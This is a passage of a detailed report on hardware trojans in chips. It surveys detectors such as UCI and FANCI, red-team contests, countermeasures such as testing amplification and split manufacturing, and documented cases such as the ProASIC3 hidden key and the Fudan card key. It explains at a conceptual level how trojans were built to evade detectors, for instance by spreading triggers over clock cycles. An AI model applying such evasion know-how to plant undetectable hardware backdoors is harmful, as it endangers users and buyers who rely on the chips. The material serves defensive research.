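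UCI lists every pair of signals in which data can flow from the first to the second. It then simulates the design on the ordinary verification tests and drops a pair as soon as its two signals differ. If two signals are still equal at the end, UCI flags all the logic between them, because an engineer could replace it with a wire without changing any test result.

The paper illustrates this with a small circuit that defeats code coverage. The circuit has two data inputs, Good and Attack, and two control bits. One line of code sets a signal X to Good if the first control bit is 0 and to Attack if it is 1. Another line does the same for a signal Y, using the second bit. The last line outputs X if the first bit is 0 and Y if it is 1. The output is Attack only when both bits are 1, so tests of the other three combinations exercise every line but produce only Good. UCI begins with eight pairs of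 signals, and those three tests eliminate seven. The remaining pair is Good and the output, and the attack lies between them.

Hicks and colleagues then planted three attacks in the Leon3, the processor that the Illinois group had altered in 2008. They ran UCI on its core pipeline with three sets of tests, one after another. The table shows how many suspicious pairs remained, with the number that belonged to the attack in parentheses.

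| Planted attack | At the start | After the Leon3's own tests | After adding certification tests | After adding custom tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a program full privileges | 3,046 (2) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |
| Redirects memory access | 3,098 (54) | 110 (8) | 94 (8) | 46 (8) |
| Trigger for shadow mode | 3,051 (8) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |

UCI flagged all three attacks. It also raised 38 false alarms each time, few enough for an engineer to check by hand. But the team had built the attacks itself and had not designed them to evade UCI.

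### How UCI failed

A year later, a group that included two of UCI's inventors tried to evade it. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues used a computer to search systematically for small circuits that behaved differently on a secret input but had no pair of connected signals that stayed equal on all other inputs. The search found 2,317 such circuits, the smallest with only two gates. The group built one into the Leon3, where it let an ordinary program take full control of the machine, and UCI did not flag it.

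A trojan only has to avoid wrong outputs during testing, and its internal signals can change as often as those of any other circuit. UCI was based on the false assumption that a dormant trojan is idle. Sturton and colleagues also considered some natural fixes to UCI, such as looking for logic that a single gate could replace, and found circuits that evaded those as well.

They noticed that more thorough testing makes UCI weaker. A test that makes two signals differ removes the pair from the list, whether the logic between them is legitimate or malicious. In the table, the tests cut the false alarms from about 3,040 to 38, but they also cleared 46 of the 54 pairs that belonged to the memory attack. More tests raise the chance of setting off the trojan directly, but that chance is negligible if the trigger is long.

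Sturton and colleagues concluded more broadly that a set of tests is an incomplete specification, because it does not define the correct output for any input outside the set. Detection based on tests alone therefore requires an assumption about what malicious logic looks like, and an attacker who knows that assumption can build malicious logic that doesn't fit it.

### FANCI and the control value

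Researchers at Columbia University developed FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification), which examines the design without running any tests on it. FANCI measures how much each wire influences the wires that depend on it. In *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, Waksman (2014) calls this measure the control value, which is the fraction of all input combinations for which flipping one input changes the output.

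Consider an AND gate with inputs A and B. When B is 0, the output is 0 whatever A is. When B is 1, the output equals A. Flipping A therefore changes the output in half the cases, and its control value is 0.5. In an exclusive-or gate, flipping either input always changes the output, so both control values are 1. In an AND gate with k inputs, flipping one of them matters only when all the others are 1, which gives

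control value = 2^−(k−1)

For four inputs this is 1/8. For 64 inputs it is about one in nine quintillion.

Waksman applies the measure to a multiplexer, a common circuit that uses two selection bits to choose one of four data inputs. Each data input has a control value of 0.25, and each selection bit has one of 0.5. He then adds 64 selection bits that change the output only if they match a secret key. Their control values are around 2⁻⁶³, far below any in the original circuit.

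FANCI cannot try every combination for a circuit with dozens of inputs, so it usually samples 32,768 of them. It then combines the control values of all the inputs that feed a wire, for instance by averaging them, and flags wires whose combined value is suspiciously low.

This approach works well against time bombs, such as a 56-bit counter that takes years to fill. FANCI does not need the counter to fill, because the design must contain logic that detects the final count. If that logic is a 56-input comparison, each input has a control value of about 2⁻⁵⁵.

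Waksman tried FANCI on designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted trojans. FANCI flagged at least one suspicious wire in every design. The false-alarm rate per wire was about 8% for the group with the smallest designs and below 1% for the others. Even at 1%, an engineer checking a block with 100,000 wires would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

### The 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge

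FANCI's developers thought the existing benchmarks were too limited and invited other researchers to attack the tool. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe the contest, part of the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. Research groups from several continents acted as red teams. Each submitted design contained exactly one trojan, and the teams could invent the design around it, so the defenders had never seen a clean version of some designs.

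The rules limited designs to 10,000 gates, though the organizers accepted some larger ones and some without source code or a specification. An undetected trojan scored one to five points, with one for a trojan that was often active and five for one that even high-quality tests would miss. The Columbia team had about three days to run FANCI on all the entries and spent about an hour per design checking the results by hand.

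FANCI caught every stealthy trojan but only a few of the frequently active ones. The three entries that the judges rated best show why:

- The University of Central Florida submitted three trojans. One waited for a 66-bit code, and FANCI found it easily because a 66-input AND gate stands out. The other two were active whenever the chip reset or during one phase of every clock cycle. FANCI missed both because their triggers were not rare.
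- New York University's Abu Dhabi team attacked two encryption circuits and a random-number generator. FANCI detected all three trojans, but two of them took considerable manual analysis.
- The University of Texas at Tyler hid a trojan in a cipher circuit. Its trigger fired often but not always, and the team had put a register between almost every pair of complex gates in the critical parts. The Columbia team could see at once that something was wrong with the design but had difficulty working out what the payload was.

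Waksman and colleagues concluded that engineers should use FANCI together with ordinary tests. A trojan that is often active should produce a wrong output during testing, while one that is rarely active should have low control values. This is sensible advice, but the Tyler entry shows that an attacker can try to design a trojan that is active too rarely for tests to catch and too often for FANCI to flag.

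The contest is better evidence than a benchmark score because outsiders who knew how FANCI worked designed the attacks. It still favored FANCI in some respects. Teams could earn up to five times as many points for stealthy trojans, the kind FANCI was built to find. No team tried to flood the tool with false alarms, and none scrambled its netlist to slow down the manual analysis. FANCI's developers also ran the defense and wrote the account of it.

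### Triggers spread over time

The registers in the Tyler entry exploited a weakness in FANCI. FANCI analyzes combinational logic, whose output depends only on its present inputs, and the prototype stopped whenever it reached a register. If an attacker divides a long comparison into steps, with a register after each, FANCI analyzes only short pieces with ordinary control values. In his thesis, Waksman guarantees that FANCI will flag stealthy combinational logic, but for triggers that unfold over several clock ticks, he reports only that some piece of combinational logic usually reveals them in practice.

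VeriTrust, another detector from 2013, looked for inputs that make no difference to the circuit's normal function, on the theory that they must belong to a trigger. Like FANCI, it flagged every Trust-Hub trojan its developers tried. By the end of 2014, researchers had published trojans that evaded both detectors by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles and mixing its inputs with inputs the circuit needs for its normal function.

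FANCI relied on the assumption that a rare condition must look rare at some point in the circuit, but each step in a trigger sequence can be common even if the whole sequence almost never occurs. VeriTrust relied on the assumption that the trigger's inputs have no other purpose. Sturton and colleagues had warned against that assumption in 2011, and had made it in their own search only because it made malicious circuits easier to recognize.

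FANCI's developers suggested treating each register as a plain wire so that the analysis could continue through it. But registers often feed back into themselves. A counter's next value, for example, depends on its present one, so the analysis would keep looping unless it had a rule for stopping.

### Proving what a circuit cannot do

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that nobody would think to test. An engineer writes a property, which is a precise statement of what the circuit must always or never do, and software tries to prove it. One common technique, model checking, searches for a state the circuit can reach that violates the property.

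For a processor, a useful property to prove would be that it enters its privileged mode only after a reset or a recognized interruption. Collins said ordinary tests leave out this "only if" condition. Sturton and colleagues acknowledged that such a proof would have exposed their own trojan. It would have required verifying only the logic that controls the switch to privileged mode.

Whole processors are much harder to check because each additional bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. Hicks and colleagues calculated that a modest processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache, has at least 2^655,872 states. In 2011, Sturton and colleagues judged that neither exhaustive simulation nor formal verification could feasibly cover a complete design. Engineers can instead work with a simplified model, or prove properties of only the small modules that matter most to security.

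A proof also covers only what the property states. Proving that a chip guards its privileged mode would not rule out the circuit by Jin and Makris, which leaks a cipher key through small variations in a radio signal. The engineer would need to think of that leak and write a property about it. Even then, a model made only of 0s and 1s does not represent the strength of a radio signal, so the engineer might be unable to express the property in it.

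Buyers seldom have a complete specification. If they did, any behavior outside it would count as malicious, and a proof could show whether the design had any. If a block's vendor also writes its specification, the buyer is relying on the party that might have planted the trojan.

### From gates to functions

The buyer of a finished chip has no netlist, so a laboratory has to recover one from pictures of every layer, without a layout to guide the software. The result is hundreds of thousands of unnamed gates, with no marked boundaries between the parts of the design. DARPA's IRIS program funded research on how to interpret such netlists.

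Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, automated much of this work. They assumed that the analyst has the netlist and a datasheet but no source code. Their software proceeds in stages:

1. It examines small groups of gates with at most six inputs and works out what each group computes. If a group outputs 1 whenever at least two of its three inputs are 1, for example, it is probably the carry of a one-bit adder.
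2. It joins matching groups into larger units. One-bit adders that pass a carry from one to the next form a multi-bit adder, and one-bit multiplexers that share a selection signal form a wider one.
3. It uses these units to work out which wires belong together as a single number, then follows those numbers through the circuit to find further units. Separate routines search for registers, memories and counters.
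4. It resolves conflicts in which two proposed units claim the same gate, choosing the combination that explains as many gates as possible.

On eight test designs, the software identified the function of between 45% and 93% of the gates. It did best on processors, which contain many repeated parts, and worst on small designs with a lot of irregular control logic. The team also analyzed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 logic elements. Removing redundant ones, such as paired inverters, left 168,730, and the software identified 68% of those in just over two hours.

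The remaining 32% is about 54,000 elements, and the Illinois group's shadow mode, with 1,341 gates, would make up only 2.5% of them. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that a trojan with a rare trigger needs counters, comparators and similar parts, which are the kinds of unit their software finds.

They tested this argument by planting two trojans. In a voting machine, a secret sequence of seven key presses sent all later votes to one candidate. The software reported an extra register and two extra multiplexers, the parts that replaced the voter's choice. In a small processor, repeating one instruction five times in a row set all later results to zero, and the software found the counter and the logic that zeroed the results.

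Subramanyan and colleagues believe that an analyst would very likely have discovered both trojans from this output. But they already knew where to look and could compare the results with those for the clean designs, and they did not test the output on an analyst who didn't know about the trojans. They also say that their software helps an analyst but does not itself detect trojans. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering Tool Set* makes the same criticism of earlier tools and describes software that also recovers the control logic.

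### How reliable is the research?

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on reverse engineering chips, FPGAs and netlists. They found plenty of work on dividing a netlist into parts and naming them, but very little on working out what the parts do together. The only published method for the last step, deciding what the recovered design is for, was manual analysis by experts. An analyst looking for a trojan needs these later steps most, because a counter, for example, is suspicious only if the design has no legitimate use for it.

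Nearly all the netlist methods also assume an error-free netlist, which imaging does not produce. One missing wire may change what a group of gates appears to compute. Only four of the papers dealt with chips made at 22 nanometers or below. The reviewers think academic laboratories cannot currently reverse-engineer the most advanced chips.

The reviewers also tested whether other people could repeat the published results. Thirty-one of the papers listed software, images or other materials as released, which came to 30 separate sets because two papers shared one. The reviewers obtained 24 complete sets and part of another. All 20 software tools in these sets ran, though 14 needed adjustments first. The reviewers reproduced at least some key results for seven papers, or 4% of all the papers in the review.

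The other 96% may still be correct. Most papers released nothing to test, and attempts that failed usually did so because a netlist, image or scoring program was missing. The reviewers spent about six hours on each set and did not ask the original researchers for help. Export rules, licenses and funding conditions sometimes prevent publication. But a military laboratory that wanted to adopt one of these methods would usually have to rebuild it from a short description, without knowing whether it works as well as the paper reports.

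### Learned detectors and the Trust-Hub benchmarks

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust each use a rule that a researcher wrote. A machine-learning detector learns its rule from labeled examples of clean and altered circuits, so its quality depends heavily on those examples. Karadağ and colleagues describe neural networks that learn from a library of known circuits to identify which operation a gate belongs to. Other networks learn to label gates or whole designs as clean or malicious, and developers commonly train and test them on Trust-Hub.

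A perfect score on Trust-Hub is weak evidence that a detector works, as the history of FANCI and VeriTrust shows. The collection contains attacks that researchers had already thought of, and the people who designed those attacks were not trying to evade later detectors. Karadağ and colleagues add that Trust-Hub appears to get limited upkeep and limited involvement from other researchers.

The designs also come in families, in which several trojans share one base circuit. If a developer trains a network on some members of a family and tests it on others, the network may score well because it has learned to recognize that circuit. Testing it on whole families left out of the training data better shows how it would do on an unfamiliar block.

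Accuracy, the share of gates that a detector labels correctly, can be misleading too. A detector that labeled every gate clean would be 99.9% accurate on the processor with shadow mode, but it would never find a trojan.

Language models are also harder to test fairly because Trust-Hub is public, and its designs may have been in their training data, along with descriptions of where the trojans are. Signal names, which FANCI ignores, can also reveal a trojan to a model when the logic alone would not. A fair test would use trojans written after the model's training ended, in designs with every comment removed and every signal renamed.

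## Can hidden functions be disabled without being found?

A trojan does no harm if its trigger never reaches it or its payload never gets out. Some researchers therefore try to make hidden circuits useless instead of looking for them. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) points out that physical inspection becomes less effective as chips grow and trojans shrink. Attackers can also design trojans to evade detectors such as FANCI.

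The defender still has to trust some part of the device. *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (Gałązka, 2024) cites a proof that no protection is possible if an untrusted manufacturer makes every part and can replace the circuit with anything. The methods differ mainly in which part the defender must trust and how large that part is.

### Breaking up the trigger

In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed preventing triggers from reaching trojans intact. They addressed trojans already in the design, for example in a third-party block, and proposed a countermeasure for each kind of trigger.

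Against a trigger that waits for a secret value, a trusted circuit scrambles the data before it enters the block. It combines each value x with a fresh random number r by exclusive-or, and applies r again when the data comes out:

(x ⊕ r) ⊕ r = x

The attacker can still send the secret value, but the block receives a random one. For a 64-bit trigger, the chance that the random value matches is 2⁻⁶⁴ each time. A short trigger would match by accident fairly often, but ordinary tests would also have set it off.

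The trusted circuit reorders events or inserts harmless ones to disrupt a trigger that waits for a particular sequence. It cuts the power at intervals to reset a trigger that relies on a counter. If the chip restarts every day, a counter that needs years to fill will never fill. But the chip has to save its work before each restart, and a counter stored in memory that survives a loss of power would keep counting.

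Scrambling is easy for a block that only stores or moves data. A block that computes has to produce a result that the trusted circuit can unscramble. This is possible for a function f with the property

f(x ⊕ r) = f(x) ⊕ f(r)

because the circuit can send x ⊕ r and r through separately and combine the answers. Most functions, including multiplication, do not have this property. Bronchain and colleagues describe the original technique as limited to specialized functions. The fallback is to run two copies of the block and compare them, which takes about twice the area.

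Waksman reports that the loss of speed and the extra area and power are small or negligible. The buyer has to trust the scrambling circuit and its source of random numbers. Waksman also considers a malicious block containing a "breaker" circuit designed to predict those numbers, and finds that an attacker with a fixed amount of chip area has only a limited chance of success.

An untrusted foundry could disable the scrambling circuit. To detect this, Waksman adds a "beacon", a harmless backdoor interwoven with the protective circuits. When a tester enters a key that the foundry never received, the beacon produces a recognizable pattern of power use. If the foundry has removed the protection, the beacon should be gone as well. This works only if the foundry cannot identify the beacon in the netlist, so Waksman also disguises the netlist.

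### Splitting the chip between two factories

Split manufacturing keeps an untrusted foundry from learning what it is making. The foundry builds the transistors, and a trusted factory adds some or all of the metal wiring. The upper wires are much coarser than the transistors, so an older and cheaper factory can make them. In 2011, IARPA started the Trusted Integrated Chips program to develop split manufacturing. A notice reprinted in SAM Daily (2011) assigned the transistor layers to offshore foundries and the wiring to trusted US facilities.

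A foundry that isn't given the wiring has trouble telling which gates check a password and which add numbers. According to slides from IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011), malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered", since the trusted factory would not connect gates that aren't in the design.

That depends on where the split comes. In the scheme on the slides, the foundry can make the first metal layer, and in other versions it can make the first three. Those layers carry power to the gates and connect neighboring ones, so the foundry could wire up a small trojan by itself. An earlier split leaves the foundry fewer layers to wire a trojan in, but the trusted factory then has to make finer wires, which reduces the cost advantage.

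The foundry can also guess the missing connections. Design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so a gate's neighbors are good candidates for its missing connections. According to a research abstract on the industry website SemiWiki, split manufacturing alone is not secure enough, and simple remedies add "tremendous" overhead in power, area and delay. Split manufacturing also doesn't help against a trojan that is already in the design.

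### Chips from several makers

A buyer can also order the same function from several manufacturers and compare the results. If two chips disagree, at least one is faulty, and with three chips a majority vote overrides a single bad one. The buyer can also split a cipher key among the chips. If the key is k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃ and each chip holds one piece, a chip that leaks its piece reveals nothing about the key.

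Mavroudis and colleagues designed a system of this kind in 2017. As Bronchain and colleagues describe it, the probability that the system is secure is

1 − pᵏ

where p is the probability that one foundry's component contains a backdoor and k is the number of independent foundries. With p = 10% and three foundries, the chance that all three components are bad is 0.1%.

Bronchain and colleagues object that nobody has an accepted way to estimate p, and that independent foundries are hard to find. The military has struggled to secure even one foundry for its most advanced chips. Foundries may also share a weakness, such as the same corrupt third-party block. And a single bad chip can stop the whole system from working, even though one honest chip is enough to protect the secret.

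### Testing amplification

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) achieves a similar reduction in risk with chips from a single, dishonest manufacturer. Its method, testing amplification, combines scrambled inputs with a random amount of testing.

The defender runs the same function on λ groups of three untrusted chips. A small trusted circuit, the master, splits every input into random-looking shares and gives one to each chip in a group. The three chips compute on their shares, passing messages only through the master. The master then reassembles each group's answer and takes a majority vote among the groups.

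Each chip receives only random-looking data, so an attacker cannot send it a secret value, and the chip cannot distinguish a test from real use. But it can still count its runs, so the tester runs each group a random number of times, from 1 to t, before using it for n real runs. Suppose the manufacturer has built a chip to fail on its millionth run. The chip passes the tests and then fails in use only if testing stopped at one of the n runs just before the millionth. At most n of the t possible stopping points are in that range, so the probability is at most n/t.

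To win the vote, the attacker needs about half the groups to fail together. Bronchain and colleagues give the resulting bound as

probability of a wrong output ≤ (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half the number of groups, rounded up. The factor of 4 allows for the many ways to choose which groups fail. With 13 groups and a thousand times as many tests as real runs, the bound is 0.004⁷, or about one in 60 quadrillion.

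The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The trojan is digital, meaning that its trigger and payload use only the chip's normal inputs and outputs. A radio signal or a leak through power use falls outside the proof.
- The manufacturer may build any circuit, even one larger than the original, but cannot break the cryptography that generates the shares.
- The master is honest, and the chips cannot communicate except through it.
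- The function always gives the same output for the same input.
- A trusted party runs the tests, chooses a separate random number for each group, and makes t much larger than n.

In 2020, Dziembowski and colleagues corrected an error in the statement of their theorem, after Bronchain's group had published this formula. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, a later paper by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, still describes a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the number of groups grows.

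Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype with one group of three FPGAs and a fourth FPGA as the master. The board cost $120 and encrypted about 2.4 million bits a second with AES, the standard cipher. They used these results to project the performance of a larger version with faster connections. The table gives the master's size in gate equivalents, a unit of area based on one simple gate.

| Testing time | Data to encrypt | Untrusted chips | Chance of a wrong output | Size of the trusted master |
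|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 bits | 15 | 2⁻⁹² | 152 |
| 1 day | 1 million bits | 21 | 2⁻⁸² | 198 |
| 1 day | 1 billion bits | 51 | 2⁻⁸⁷ | 430 |
| 7 days | 1 billion bits | 39 | 2⁻⁸⁹ | 337 |

The buyer has to vouch for a circuit roughly one-seventh the size of the smallest published AES circuits, which need about 2,400 gate equivalents. A laboratory could examine so few gates far more thoroughly than a whole processor. The 39-chip version would cost about $640, but its main drawback is the testing. At the projected speed of around 30 million bits a second, a week of tests would allow about half a minute of encryption. That might be acceptable for a device that protects a few vital messages, but it would hardly be acceptable for a radar.

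### Cheaper guarantees

Other schemes with security proofs relax one of these demands and give something up in return. In verifiable computation, the untrusted chip sends a short mathematical proof of correctness with each answer, which the master checks. This needs no testing phase and has no limit on the number of runs. But the master is more complex, and a trojan can shut the device down by sending bad proofs.

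*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* uses 12 ordinary copies of a chip, which could be chips the buyer already owns. The master sends the same input to a random selection of them and checks that the answers agree. After up to T tests of each chip, either the master will almost certainly catch the trojans, or at most about one output in T will be wrong. No scheme this simple can do much better, because the manufacturer can make every copy fail on the same tiny, random set of inputs, which T tests will probably miss.

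The proof applies only if inputs are random and independent of one another and the chip keeps no memory of earlier ones. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the inputs, like the one who sent the Illinois processor a network packet. Even rare wrong outputs are dangerous in a cipher chip, since they could leak parts of the key.

Gałązka also describes a scheme against a weaker attacker, who can tamper with a circuit but cannot change how its gates are connected. The scheme makes the circuit up to 20 times larger, but a small, fixed set of tests is enough however many times the circuit is used.

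### Leaving no room in the layout

A foundry that adds a trojan needs space for it. Gates sit in rows divided into small slots called placement sites, and every layout has empty ones. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a version of A2, the trojan that stores charge in a capacitor, may need only 20 sites.

The designer has to fill the gaps with gates that the chip needs, because the foundry can remove filler cells without affecting the chip. One way to do this is logic locking, which inserts gates controlled by a secret key. For example, an exclusive-or gate on a wire inverts the signal when its key bit is 1. The chip works only with the right key, which a trusted party loads after manufacture. The foundry therefore cannot tell which gates it could safely remove, and has more trouble working out where to attach a trojan.

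The buyer has to trust whoever loads the key and the memory that holds it. The lock also has to resist analysis, because researchers have trained neural networks to guess keys from the pattern of surrounding gates. Wang and colleagues combined locking with tightly packed layouts and report that their designs withstood four published attacks on locks, with reasonable overhead.

### The 7-nanometer contest

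In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues describe a harder test of packed layouts, a contest they ran in early 2023. It used six encryption and hashing circuits of about 10,000 to 260,000 cells, in a realistic 7-nanometer technology that universities had developed for research. Fourteen teams registered as defenders, but only four, with 23 designers in all, got through the qualifying round. Most of the others said they lacked the people or the time.

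The defenders could rearrange the layouts freely, but they had to preserve the circuit's function, meet its timing and follow the design rules that make a chip manufacturable. They could not use filler cells. The teams shrank the chips, moved cells to break up gaps, and added working gates and longer wires. Most of the layouts were smaller than the originals and no worse in quality, so the main drawback was the labor, an estimated 3,240 hours.

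A red team of three spent about 1,080 hours on the attack. They wrote 36 trojans, six per circuit, which leaked secrets, corrupted results or wasted power. Each added less than 0.5% to the number of cells. The team inserted them with the standard software that engineers use to make late corrections to a layout. In its most aggressive mode, the attack first made room by removing unnecessary buffers (gates that only strengthen a signal) and shrinking oversized gates, then moved other cells aside as needed.

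This mode fitted every trojan into every layout, but usually broke design rules or timing limits. On the layouts of the three best teams, only one of 108 combinations of trojan and layout had no violations. After the contest, the red team improved its software, which raised the number to 18. It estimated that adding manual repairs could make about 84% free of violations. It considered layouts with more than 30 broken design rules generally beyond repair.

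Packing the layout tightly did not protect the circuit for a cipher called CAST. The winning team had removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent sites, the contest's threshold for an exploitable region. The red team still inserted a trojan that leaked secret data, without breaking any design rules. No team eliminated all the free sites in any circuit, and some layouts were over 90% full. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to think a sufficiently full layout leaves no room for a trojan.

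The 84% somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage. The defenders had no chance to respond to the improved software, and the organizers told the red team which registers held sensitive data, which a real foundry might have to work out for itself. Nobody manufactured the chips, and the red team had not designed the trojans to avoid detection. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests of finished chips might have exposed them.

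A packed layout could still help an inspector. If an attacker has to move and shrink gates to fit a trojan in, the chip will differ from the trusted layout in many more places, giving a comparison like the one in Bochum more chances to catch the trojan. The contest did not test this, but Knechtel and colleagues suggest a future contest in which defenders design layouts that both resist trojans and make them easier to detect.

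## Have hardware trojans turned up in real equipment?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a US weapon. Researchers have found hidden functions in chips on the market, including one the military uses, but the chips' designers probably put them there. In the other well-known cases, either the sabotage was outside the chip or nobody has produced an altered part to support the accusation.

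### The hidden key in the ProASIC3

The best-documented case in a chip with military uses is the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, which later became part of Microsemi. According to eeNews Europe, Actel launched the chip in 2005, and it was used in military and aerospace designs, including the Boeing 787. Actel advertised that nobody could read a customer's design back out of the chip by any method, which matters to an army whose equipment may be captured.

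In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods showed that the chip did have a way to read the design. They started with the JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming chips. Actel did not document the port's commands, but its design software produced programming files that contained many of them. The researchers then tried the remaining commands and found registers that the files did not mention. One unlisted function required a 128-bit key.

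They recovered the key by measuring the chip's power use while they tried different guesses. The circuit disguised its power use so well that, by their estimate, finding the key with conventional measurements would take about 2,000 years. With a more sensitive sensor they designed, it took about a day. The key let them read the customer's design and rewrite protected memory. Other hidden functions helped them recover a design from an erased chip. They found the same access in Actel's Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion chips. Because this access is built into the silicon, no software update can remove it.

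Microsemi replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. The company said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings without access to the researchers' equipment. DecryptedTech quotes its statement that the function was an internal test facility, disabled in every chip it shipped. Microsemi added that once a customer had programmed a chip, only that customer's passcode could give access to the facility. The researchers answered, according to Computerwoche, that this protection depended on a special fuse that the company did not tell customers to program. They could also extract the passcode within hours.

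Skorobogatov later wrote on his web page, *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. This only partly settles the dispute, because a test interface can also bypass the security that the maker advertised. Skorobogatov and Woods argued that the access was deliberate, since it had its own key, its own defenses against power measurement and traces in Actel's design software, but none of this shows that Actel meant to harm its customers.

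Early news reports blamed China, but in ZDNet Australia's *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, Skorobogatov said that the American manufacturer had inserted the function. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham argued that adding anything so complex to a finished design would be prohibitively difficult for a factory, which could more easily flip a bit to re-enable a function that the designer had switched off. Graham thought the function was a debugging aid, but he acknowledged a reader's strong objection that Actel had explicitly told customers no such function existed.

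The function was part of the chip's design, so neither using a trusted foundry nor comparing the chip with Actel's layout would have caught it. The researchers who found it were promoting their scanning method and seeking funds to test more chips, but Microsemi's later confirmation makes this conflict of interest less of a concern.

### One key for every Fudan card

A second case involved the contactless cards that hotels and offices use to open doors. Many follow MIFARE Classic, a design by the Dutch company NXP. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a compatible chip, the FM11RF08S, that resisted every known attack requiring only the card. In *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen (2024) describes how he found a hidden key in the chip while working at the French security company Quarkslab.

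Each sector of the card's memory is protected by two keys that the user chooses. Only two commands should start a login, one for each key. Teuwen tried other command values and found that the card responded to 16. Eight of those rejected the correct user keys, which suggested that they required a different one. He guessed that many sectors shared a single hidden key, so he tried an attack he had just developed against reused keys. The attack recovered the key in two minutes, and the key worked on every FM11RF08S he could test.

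With the hidden key, an attacker can read any user data on the card, even data the card's settings mark as unreadable. The hidden key also makes the user's keys much easier to recover, though it does not reveal them directly. In one trial, Teuwen recovered 32 random keys in about 17 minutes. A supplier who recorded 36 bytes from each card before delivery could later break that card's keys almost instantly.

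Fudan's earlier cards, which date back to at least 2007, had a similar function with a different key. That key also opened some old cards from the German company Infineon and the Dutch company NXP, including NXP cards made between 1998 and 2000. This weakens the theory of a Chinese plot, since NXP's cards had the function first, as far as anyone knows. Fudan may have copied a test function along with the rest of the design, but nobody has confirmed this. Quarkslab (2024) gives no explanation from Fudan. It reports that the Fudan cards were found in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and warns that many buyers probably think they have genuine MIFARE cards.

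Both discoveries began with undocumented commands sent through a connection that any owner of the chip can use. Such a search would not reveal a trojan that activates only when a particular 64-bit value appears on an internal bus. The public record is therefore biased toward hidden functions that are relatively easy to find.

### Sabotage that passed inspection

The clearest recent example of supply-chain sabotage is the September 2024 attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Thousands of pagers belonging to its members exploded almost simultaneously on September 17, and two-way radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager operation. As far as is publicly known, the sabotage did not depend on an altered chip.

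Reuters reported that the attackers had hidden a thin sheet of plastic explosive inside the battery pack, without a conventional metal detonator. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners, but the attackers had built them to pass that kind of inspection. The scanners raised no alarm, and Hezbollah's members used the pagers for months. Like a hardware trojan, the pagers worked normally until a remote trigger set off a destructive payload.

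### Accusations without an altered part

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server motherboards from Supermicro, a California company. Krebs on Security (2018) notes that the magazine relied partly on six current and former senior national security officials, and that Amazon, Apple and Supermicro categorically denied most of the claims. The alleged implant was a separate chip on the circuit board, so it should have been possible to find without an electron microscope.

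Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, objected that Bloomberg had not produced "a single affected motherboard" (MacRumors, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract*, 2018). The company then reviewed its products and found no malicious chips, according to MeriTalk. An outside security firm it hired also found none. Graham (2018) thought manufacturing was so lax that some intelligence agency had probably carried out such an attack somewhere, but he considered Bloomberg's reporting too weak to believe.

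Bloomberg repeated its claims in February 2021 and added, according to DatacenterDynamics, that US officials had kept Supermicro servers off classified networks but left many others alone to avoid alerting China. Supermicro (2021) replied by quoting the National Security Agency as saying that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, called the original investigation "widely disputed". Supermicro had an obvious interest in denying the story. But many customers own its boards and could have photographed an extra chip, and nobody has published a verified example in the eight years since the original story. This is strong evidence against a large operation but weaker evidence against one aimed at a few servers.

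China made a similar accusation against an American company in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

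The oldest of these stories has the least support. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syrian radar failed to give warning. Bloggers speculated that someone had built a kill switch into the radar's processors. Tatum repeats the story as a rumor in his thesis. No one has produced the chip, a technical report or a named witness. Jamming or an intrusion into the air-defense network could also explain the failure.

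### Counterfeits are plentiful

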